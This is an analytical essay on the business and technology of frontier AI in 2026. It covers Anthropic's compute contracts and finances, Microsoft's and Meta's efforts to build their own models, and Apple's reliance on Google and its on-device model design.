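In the spring of 2026 Anthropic could not keep up with demand, and it counted use of Claude during the busiest hours more heavily against subscribers' allowances, as Alderson (2026) describes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for most of the capacity of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site. After several extensions to the deal, the payment rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

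For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the figures from its amended filing:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

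Quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, the company made a profit. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that lenders can convert into shares.

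The same filing lists about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic is betting that its sales will keep growing fast, much as OpenAI bet in 2020 that its trend line would stay straight, but Anthropic's forecast is based on only a few years of data.

Some of the money goes to Anthropic's shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out the terms at the company's stock market debut on 19 November in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

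| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the offering price | about $161 billion | about $147 billion |
| Cash invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Least that Anthropic must spend | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Anthropic must pay these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, though a cap currently prevents that. Neither company's shares carry voting rights. Both sell models that compete with Claude, and both also sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. In 2023 Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but from January to September 2026 the share was about 44%. Anthropic told investors that these three partners "simultaneously serve as our investors,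 customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Chip suppliers have similar arrangements. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the 9% annual interest to the debt every quarter, and at that rate a debt grows by more than half in five years. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contracts.

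### Who has the stronger position

One reading is that the specialist labs hold the scarce knowledge and that compute is just a large purchase. Airlines buy their aircraft, but few people would say that aircraft makers therefore run the airlines. Amazon and Google had more computing than any start-up and had their own models, yet they put about $51 billion into Anthropic. Presumably they did not think they could build the same thing more cheaply themselves. Anthropic can also make its suppliers compete for its business. Its May 2026 funding announcement, also published by the Singaporean state investor GIC, listed agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. Anthropic is also building its own infrastructure.

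Colossus 1 is the best single piece of evidence for this reading. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok. The network was ageing, the chips came from several Nvidia generations, and there were delays in connecting the site to two others more than ten miles away. During training, chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model, so the slowest chip or connection holds up all the others. Anthropic nonetheless rented the site for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's engineers might have been more skilled, but the company may simply have had an easier use for the site. Answering customers' questions requires much less coordination between distant chips than training does, and Anthropic was turning away customers' requests for lack of capacity.

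On the other reading, the cloud and chip companies hold the lasting power, because they keep their data centres even when knowledge spreads to rivals. Every lab in this section began with people who had learned their trade elsewhere, and xAI caught up in less than two years. Anthropic has already had to cut prices, which together with contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Amazon and Google earn money from Anthropic by renting it computing capacity, selling access to its models and owning shares in it, and they would still have their data centres if customers left Claude for another model. They can also see some of Anthropic's pricing, and Anthropic has warned investors that they might put their own computing needs first when capacity is short.

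SpaceX fits this second reading better than the first. Musk told employees that renting out its chips could earn more than using them all for its own AI, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. In August he briefly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The AI division now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, so a company can fail at building frontier models and still earn a lot from other companies' models, as Teece's theory of complementary assets predicts.

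Even so, high rents during a shortage are weak evidence of lasting power. Moon (2026) reports in *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* that Google, a cloud company with its own chips, is paying that sum to rent computing from a rocket company. In such a shortage, nearly anyone with working chips can charge a great deal, but only until enough new data centres open. The first reading also better explains how the labs got to the front, since none of the three owned much computing when it started. It is less certain whether they can keep the profits.

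The SpaceX contract may soon provide a test. It could be worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but its initial terms end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk has described the arrangement as short-term. If he took the chips back and Anthropic moved the work elsewhere without losing customers or falling behind, compute would look like an ordinary purchase. If Anthropic had to ration Claude again and SpaceX used the recovered chips to return to the front, chip owners would look much stronger.

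Profit margins would also be informative once compute gets cheaper. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters, mainly because of the expensive short-term capacity. If rents fall and Anthropic keeps most of the saving, its customers must see something in Claude that they can't easily get elsewhere. If it has to pass on the saving by cutting prices, rival labs probably know how to build much the same thing. If the cloud companies take the saving through higher marketplace fees, their hold over customers matters more than the chips or the research.

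## Microsoft and Meta: paying for a lab's models and hiring its researchers

Microsoft invested $1 billion in the specialist lab OpenAI in July 2019, years before Amazon and Google bought into Anthropic. In return, OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Meta (Facebook until 2021) had its own AI research group from 2013 and let outsiders download many of its models. When those models fell behind in 2025, it spent billions of dollars to bring in people from other companies. Neither firm lacked chips or money, so comparing them is mostly useful for learning about know-how.

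### The contracts with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times.

| Date | Main terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's only cloud provider |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model itself, while other customers can only send it queries |
| January 2023 | Microsoft commits a reported $10 billion more and builds OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software |
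| January 2025 | OpenAI may get new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply it |
| October 2025 | Microsoft takes a 27% stake, keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and may pursue the most advanced AI on its own |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence stops being exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud |

Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025, roughly ten times the $13 billion or so that Microsoft had invested. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, though the April 2026 agreement capped the total, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) notes that the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models had helped Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom.

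PPC Land describes two sets of rights in the October 2025 terms of Microsoft's licence. One covers models and products, including their weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning them. The other covers "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. These research rights end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. OpenAI had defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's technology, but before October 2025 OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from later models.

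In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, so Microsoft never had to test that claim.

### What a licence leaves out

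With GPT-4's weights, Microsoft could run the model, adapt it for office software and study its answers. The weights alone did not enable it to design the next model, because the tacit knowledge stayed with OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's research rights also covered confidential methods, but a written method is most useful to people who have already trained a large model and can tell which steps matter.

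Microsoft had good researchers. In 2015, a group at its Beijing laboratory introduced ResNet, a design for very deep networks whose main technique the Transformer also uses. Its first author, Kaiming He, left for Facebook the next year. From 2023, other Microsoft researchers built the Phi series of small models, training them partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. The Phi models did well for their size, but the approach relied on a stronger model that someone else had trained.

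A manager who can already sell the best model available under license also has trouble justifying billions of dollars for a worse one, even if the staff would learn a lot from building it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said after the October 2025 deal that the company's earlier contract had barred it from pursuing AGI independently and had limited the size of the models it could train. Because Microsoft had agreed not to build a frontier model, its lack of one before that deal is weak evidence about tacit knowledge.

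Even so, there are signs that OpenAI did not share its knowledge freely with Microsoft. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Suleyman had shouted at an OpenAI employee on a video call because he thought OpenAI was handing over new technology too slowly. This is a press account of one call, but the problem is plausible, because it is much easier to require a lab to deliver files under a contract than to make busy researchers teach a customer who might become a competitor.

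### Hiring Inflection's staff

Suleyman had come to Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, a start-up he had founded in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, employed around 70 people and ran a chatbot called Pi. Two weeks before the move, it announced a model that, by its own tests, came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff without buying the company.

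In a deal of this kind, the large firm offers jobs to the people it wants and pays the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The start-up passes money on to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the staff they had funded. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly as a licence fee and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a modest profit. The company kept its name, its models and its remaining cash, appointed a new chief executive and turned from chatbots for the public to software for businesses. It no longer competed at the frontier, because it had lost the people who could have trained a rival to GPT-4. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI when it rehired Noam Shazeer later that year.

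The arrangement also generally avoids the US requirement to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, and then to wait. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and neither does hiring employees. Officials can still investigate afterwards, but by then the team is spread across the new employer's projects and is hard to reassemble. The UK's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was in substance a merger, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business. It cleared the deal because Pi had few British users and Inflection was a weak competitor, so the decision is useful to regulators mainly as a precedent.

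In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's investment partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using documents obtained through compulsory orders. All three partnerships gave the cloud company a share in the lab's equity or revenue and some rights over its decisions, and required the lab to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The cloud companies also received technical and business information that others couldn't get. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other firms to obtain chips and skilled people, and more expensive for a lab to change its cloud provider. They did not find that any partnership had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners objected to the passages on possible harm to competition.

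The later contracts eased one of these worries, since OpenAI can now sell and buy elsewhere, but not the worry about privileged information. In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had privately compared its newest model with OpenAI's, using technical information it held about them, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. An equally talented start-up would not have had that information to compare its own model against.

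### Microsoft's own models

Suleyman's group released its first large model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, 17 months after Microsoft hired from Inflection. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 H100 chips. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the model entered a public ranking based on human votes in 13th place for text, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. xAI had taken about as long to go from its first chatbot to the top of the same ranking.

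In November 2025, free of the old limits, Microsoft set up a team to build what *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) calls superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. The team's leader, Ali Farhadi, previously ran the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind the OLMo models, and Microsoft has also hired several of his former colleagues. In an interview in *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), he describes the long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

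The group released MAI Thinking 1, its first reasoning model, in June 2026. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. In each layer, a small router picks eight of 512 sub-networks, so about 35 billion of roughly a trillion parameters are active at a time. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, all written by people as far as the developers could ensure. By the 6*ND* rule, counting only active parameters, training took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 20 times as many as for GPT-3. Two years earlier, Meta had used six times as many operations for its largest Llama model as Microsoft used for MAI Thinking 1.

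Microsoft had a licence to some of the best models it could have used for distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Yet Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* rules out distillation from other companies' models, on the ground that an imitator is tied to the original model's design choices. If Microsoft kept to this, the results reflect its own skill. In Microsoft's tests, MAI Thinking 1 correctly answered 97.0% of the questions in a 2025 mathematics competition, against 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It trailed leading models in graduate-level science and some programming tasks. These results showed a competent model of moderate size rather than a frontier one.

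Microsoft announced the model's successor, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October 2026, after 38 days of pretraining on 16,000 newer Nvidia chips. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Suleyman told staff that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute. In November he gave a public figure for its log-perplexity, another name for loss. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) compares that figure with OpenAI's own. The last column converts log-perplexity into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

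| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 (behind MAI Thinking 1) | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model behind its recent mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% |

All these figures come from OpenAI's private test set, and Suleyman said the two companies' models split text into tokens in the same way, which makes the numbers comparable. He was more cautious in public than he had been with staff, saying MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model rather than better. It had covered about 60% of the distance from GPT-4 to OpenAI's best. OpenAI had also released several newer models by then.

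Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November, but its reasoning model was still MAI Thinking 1. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) emphasizes cost instead, and says MAI Code 2 achieves 96% of the coding performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. Cheaper models of this quality may be enough for much of Microsoft's business. Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reports that by July the company had already moved some features of its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its models, which it would have left to OpenAI if it were only reselling OpenAI's models.

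### Meta's research group and Llama

Facebook founded its research group, FAIR, in December 2013, weeks before Google bought DeepMind, which Facebook had also wanted to buy. FAIR was led by Yann LeCun, who kept his post as a professor at New York University. He had helped invent the kind of neural network that AlexNet used. FAIR published most of its work. Its most widely used product was probably PyTorch, free software for building neural networks, which OpenAI adopted as its standard in 2020. Judged by absorptive capacity, few firms were better prepared for ChatGPT.

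FAIR researchers released LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, in line with DeepMind's work on scaling. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had leaked them publicly. A separate product group developed later versions, which allowed most commercial uses. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and roughly matched the best closed models of the time.

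Meta had the expertise then, but was already losing the researchers who had it. Several LLaMA authors left within months to found or join Mistral, a French specialist lab. By May 2025, only three of the 14 were still at Meta, according to Business Insider.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. An experimental version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, initially placed second in the human-vote ranking. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd. The ranking's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The ranking episode supports part of what he said, but he had not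 built Llama 4 and was by then promoting a different approach. Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth.

### The hiring of 2025

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded in June 2025 by having Meta buy 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises people to label and write training data, for $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took a few colleagues with him. The stake carried no votes, which made the deal look less like a takeover, but the deal soon hurt Scale. Google and OpenAI, both large customers, withdrew their work, presumably because they didn't want a supplier part-owned by a rival to see what they were training on. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff.

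Wang's experience was in data, not in training frontier models, so Zuckerberg also recruited from the labs. He put all of Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Shengjia Zhao its chief scientist. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Those who leave may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they keep their knowledge of what usually goes wrong in a large training run.

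Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million to sign, and a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, another researcher, had turned down an offer of as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate, and Tulloch joined a few months later. These figures come from rivals and unnamed sources, and they include shares and bonuses that may never pay out in full. The reported $250 million for Deitke is more than 16 times what Google paid for each of the three Toronto researchers in 2012.

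Such prices are more reasonable than they look. daily.dev reports that Meta plans capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. An idea that made the equipment bought with that money 1% more productive would be worth over $1 billion. But Meta can't know in advance who will have the idea, and in a team of hundreds it may not know afterwards who had it.

Some recruits left almost immediately, and at least two returned to OpenAI within a month. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, many of them at FAIR, but spared the new group training its next model. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models could not lead to human-level intelligence, so his departure reflects the end of FAIR's independence more than Meta's ability to train such models. Newspaper accounts of resentment between established staff and highly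 paid newcomers may well be accurate, but they were a poor guide to what the new group would produce.

### What outside tests found

The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis scored it at 52 on its own index of general ability, behind only three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and Scout 13. The jump overstates how much Meta had learned, because Muse Spark could reason at length before answering, while the Llama 4 models answered at once. Other labs had already developed this technique and published part of it. Muse Spark was also weaker at long practical tasks than at answering hard questions.

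Meta then improved the model quickly. On a later, harder version of the index, the April model scored 43, its July successor 51 and the August version 54, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. The leader at the time, Claude Opus 5, scored 61. These independent figures are a useful correction to Meta's claim in July that its model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

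Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark's score on a test of office work, which is rated like chess, rose from 1371 to 1631 in a month. On the usual chess scale, the newer version would win about 82% of comparisons with the older one but still lose about 78% to Opus 5. On a test of factual knowledge, the August model scored higher even though it got slightly fewer answers right (38%, down from 41%), because it more often declined to answer instead of guessing. The gain in September came mostly from one test that simulates customer service at a bank.

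Targeted gains like these raise the suspicion, as Llama 4 did, that Meta was training for the tests. To address this, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced two larger models on 12 October, compares scores on tasks like those Meta had trained for with scores on tasks it had not targeted. The stronger new model, Muse Wonder Full, did better on the untargeted tasks than the older model's trend predicted, which Meta attributes to a larger base model. The comparison is sensible, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

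Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the outside index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Another October report gave Astra 57, perhaps at a different reasoning setting. Either way, Meta was close to the leaders for the first time since Llama 3.1. Meta's top Muse models are closed, but it published a small one, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, under a more permissive licence than Llama 4's.

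### What each firm got for its money

Microsoft's investment gave it a valuable stake, early products and years of cloud revenue, but not a team that could train a frontier model. By late 2026, more than seven years after first investing, it had a promising base model. Meta took a year to go from a failed release to fourth place on an independent index, and its new division needed only about nine months of that year.

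That comparison makes Meta look better than it should, because for most of those seven years Microsoft was not trying, or was not allowed to try. Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025 and took 11 months to finish pretraining MAI-Base-2. Meta and Microsoft therefore moved at a similar pace once each had decided to build a model and had hired people with experience. Microsoft also seems to have paid much less for its hires. However, it started with a team from Inflection, and its best results are its own measurements of an unfinished model.

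Meta already had plenty of chips and hundreds of researchers when it trained Llama 4, so a shortage of researchers can't explain that model's failure, and chips alone can't explain the company's later recovery. The new hires brought recent experience from the leading labs, and Meta reorganized at the same time to give one group control of its main model. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much each change contributed, but if the reorganization mattered most, Meta could have achieved the same recovery for far less than $14.3 billion.

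Firms can lose the researchers they hire, as Google and xAI have. Microsoft's licence, by contrast, lasts until 2032. Many of Meta's reported pay packages run for four years or more, so the main test of whether it can keep the people who built Muse will come around 2029, when they can collect the last of their shares and leave.

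## Apple: strong in phones and chips, and reliant on Google for models

Apple announced its own models in 2024, but by January 2026 it had agreed to base their successors on the models of Google, its main rival in phone software. Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction, starting with another company's models and now working towards its own. Apple had almost every other advantage a firm could want, so it is probably the best test of whether success elsewhere in computing carries over to AI.

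More than two billion Apple devices were in use. Apple had designed the main processors in its phones since 2010 and in its Macs since 2020, and from 2017 its phone chips had special circuits for running neural networks. It also had plenty of money. In its 2024 financial year, Apple spent about $95 billion buying back its own shares, roughly ten times what it spent on buildings and equipment. In 2018 it had hired John Giannandrea, who had run search and AI at Google, to lead its AI work.

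Apple put Siri, an AI voice assistant, on the iPhone in October 2011, three years before Amazon released Alexa. The early Siri mostly matched what people said to a list of tasks that programmers had prepared. Apple learned a lot from it about microphones, accents and simple tasks such as setting timers, but probably very little about training a language model.

### The Siri that Apple promised

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. The features used a model of about 3 billion parameters that ran on the device and a larger one on Apple's own servers (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's third-generation Foundation Models explained*). In its press release, Apple (2024) promised a Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's messages and emails, and take hundreds of new actions in apps. Users could agree to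 send questions outside Siri's range to ChatGPT, so Apple relied on a specialist lab from the start.

One of Apple's examples for the more personalized Siri was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) explains why answering it is hard. Siri has to find the flight in a message, distinguish this week's trip from one in 2019, and look up the live arrival time. Users who drive to the airport because of a wrong answer will not trust Siri again soon.

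In March 2025 Apple said these personal features would take "longer than we thought". It also withdrew a 2024 advertisement for them, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg account of an internal meeting in which a Siri manager said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Even a fairly reliable model can fail this often on requests with several steps. If a request has three steps and each one succeeds 93% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 80% of the time.

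Apple's organisation made things worse. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026) relays a report by The Information on a dispute between Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and the team that built its models. Federighi concluded that the models did not run well enough on devices. The team thought he was blaming them for optimisation work that was his own engineers' job, and some members complained that Apple had not told them clearly how it would use their models.

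Federighi also reportedly preferred software whose behaviour designers could specify in advance, which isn't possible with a language model. This fits the pattern Henderson and Clark described, because a review process that had worked well for the iPhone for years was a poor way to judge a product that sometimes gives different answers to the same question.

### The agreement with Google

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026). They said that Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models", and that the next generation of those models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

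Siri still had problems even with better models. A month after the statement, Bloomberg's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that testing had gone badly and that Apple might spread features planned for March over later updates. Connecting a model reliably to a person's mail, calendar and apps was evidently a separate problem that Google could not solve for Apple.

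Apple (2026) presented its new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June and released it as a beta in the autumn, more than two years after first promising it. At launch it was not available in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

### Five models

A research post by Apple from the same day describes the third generation of its Foundation Models.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
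| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | On the device | Everyday text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | On newer devices with more memory | Dictation and expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most requests too large for a device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and using software tools |

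Apple did not give the sizes of the server models. The 20-billion-parameter model is the most original of the five and draws most on Apple's knowledge of hardware.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters into a phone

A device normally has to load a whole language model into DRAM, its fast working memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes 40 gigabytes, and an iPhone 17 Pro has 12. Apple compresses its models, but even at half a byte per parameter, this one would take 10 gigabytes and leave hardly any room for apps. Flash memory, where a phone keeps its photos, is much larger but also much slower.

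Apple's researchers had been working on this for years. Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *LLM in a flash*, ran a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta on a MacBook with enough working memory for only half of it. They measured how long the computer spent reading parameters from flash for each token and added their techniques one at a time.

| Technique added | Read per token | Reading speed | Time |
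|---|---|---|---|
| None: read the whole model | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in DRAM | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Predict which units the token will need | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Keep what recent tokens used | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Store weights that work together side by side | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

Predicting which units were needed cut the data by a factor of seven but saved only a third of the time, because flash is slow at fetching many small scattered pieces. Rearranging the weights into larger pieces then nearly halved the time without cutting the data further. Neither effect would be apparent from the number of calculations alone.

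The prediction worked because most units in that model output exactly zero for any given token. The best recent models use a different mathematical function, and their units rarely do. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, therefore trained a model to work with parts of itself missing. A Transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters, multiply their input *X* by one table of weights, apply a simple function σ, and multiply by a second table. The researchers added a mask *m*, a list with one entry for each unit in the middle:

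$$F(X,m)=\bigl(\sigma(XW_1)\odot m\bigr)W_2$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where *m* is zero, the matching column of *W*<sub>1</sub> and row of *W*<sub>2</sub> have no effect, so the device doesn't need to load them. A separate small network of 302 million parameters computes the mask from the prompt. To train this network and the model together, the researchers cut texts into chunks and used each chunk to select which parameters the model could use to predict the next chunk.

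They cut a 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion active parameters this way. The reduced model came close to the original and beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by about 8 points on coding and 5 on mathematics, although the ordinary model had trained on nearly twice as much text.

AFM 3 Core Advanced combines the two lines of work:

1. The full model stays in flash memory, and a small block in working memory reads the user's prompt.
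2. That block picks a set of experts (groups of feed-forward weights) that suit the prompt.
3. The device copies those experts into working memory and joins them to shared weights that every request uses. The result is an ordinary small model.
4. This small model writes the answer. Every so often the device picks experts again and swaps in any that have changed.

An ordinary mixture of experts, such as Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1, can switch experts at every token, which would be slow on a phone. Four billion parameters at half a byte each take up 2 gigabytes, which a phone reading 6 gigabytes a second would load in about a third of a second. Loading them for each token would limit the phone to about three tokens a second, while loading them once per prompt adds a short wait. Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each feature, between 1 and 4 billion, so dictation doesn't use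 more than it needs.

A good choice depends on the speed of the flash storage, the right chunk size, and how much memory the rest of the phone can spare. Apple designs the processor, decides how much memory each phone gets and writes the operating system, and few AI developers control all three. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the design "a notable accomplishment" but adds that Google also has experience running models on phones.

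Still, this is skill at running a model, and a company can have it without being able to train a good one. Alizadeh and colleagues ran their tests on models from Meta, Microsoft and others. Apple's published results for AFM 3 Core Advanced are also narrow, covering speech but giving no score for answers to written questions. Human judges scored the model's voices at 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing system, and preferred its dictation by 44.7% to 17.6%.

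### What came from Google

After the June announcement, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told journalists that the first four models in the table were trained on Apple's own data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. This is distillation, done with Google's permission. He said the fifth, Cloud Pro, was similar in quality to Google's best. Federighi stressed that Apple used none of the models Google gives its own customers, none of the Gemini app's code, and no Google Search.

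These statements don't establish who built the "common initial foundation" that, according to Apple's research post, all the models shared before Apple adapted them. Apple's researchers did most of the building themselves if they pretrained it from scratch and used Gemini's outputs only later, but they mainly customised someone else's model if Google supplied it. The joint statement's phrase "based on Google's Gemini models" suggests that Google supplied the foundation, while Subramanya's account suggests that Apple pretrained it, but neither is precise enough to settle the question.

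Apple did the pretraining on rented Google TPU chips, as it had for its 2024 models. Apple is one of the world's best chip designers, but it built its processors to run software on little power in phones and computers. That experience has not yet enabled it to replace the large linked systems that training requires.

For Cloud Pro, Apple had to extend Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling requests that are too large for a device. A phone encrypts the request, and a server answers it without keeping the data. The phone sends data only to servers whose software Apple has approved and published for inspection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company applied these rules to Nvidia chips in Google's buildings. Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine involved, and for the most sensitive parts it requires proof from at least two independent suppliers that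 nobody has tampered with them. Apple also continues to run its own servers, and the financial terms of the hosting are not public, according to InfoQ (2026).

This is a strength in governing AI, and it came from Apple's older work on phone security. Outside researchers can check a promise Apple makes about privacy. They can't use the same system to check whether Siri's answers are true, and it doesn't affect who is liable for a harmful answer.

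### Apple's evaluation

In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred answers from AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and those from the company's 2025 server model on 8.7%, and presumably had no preference on the rest. The gain was smaller for the on-device model, AFM 3 Core, which graders preferred on 45.6% of prompts, compared with 23.3% for its predecessor.

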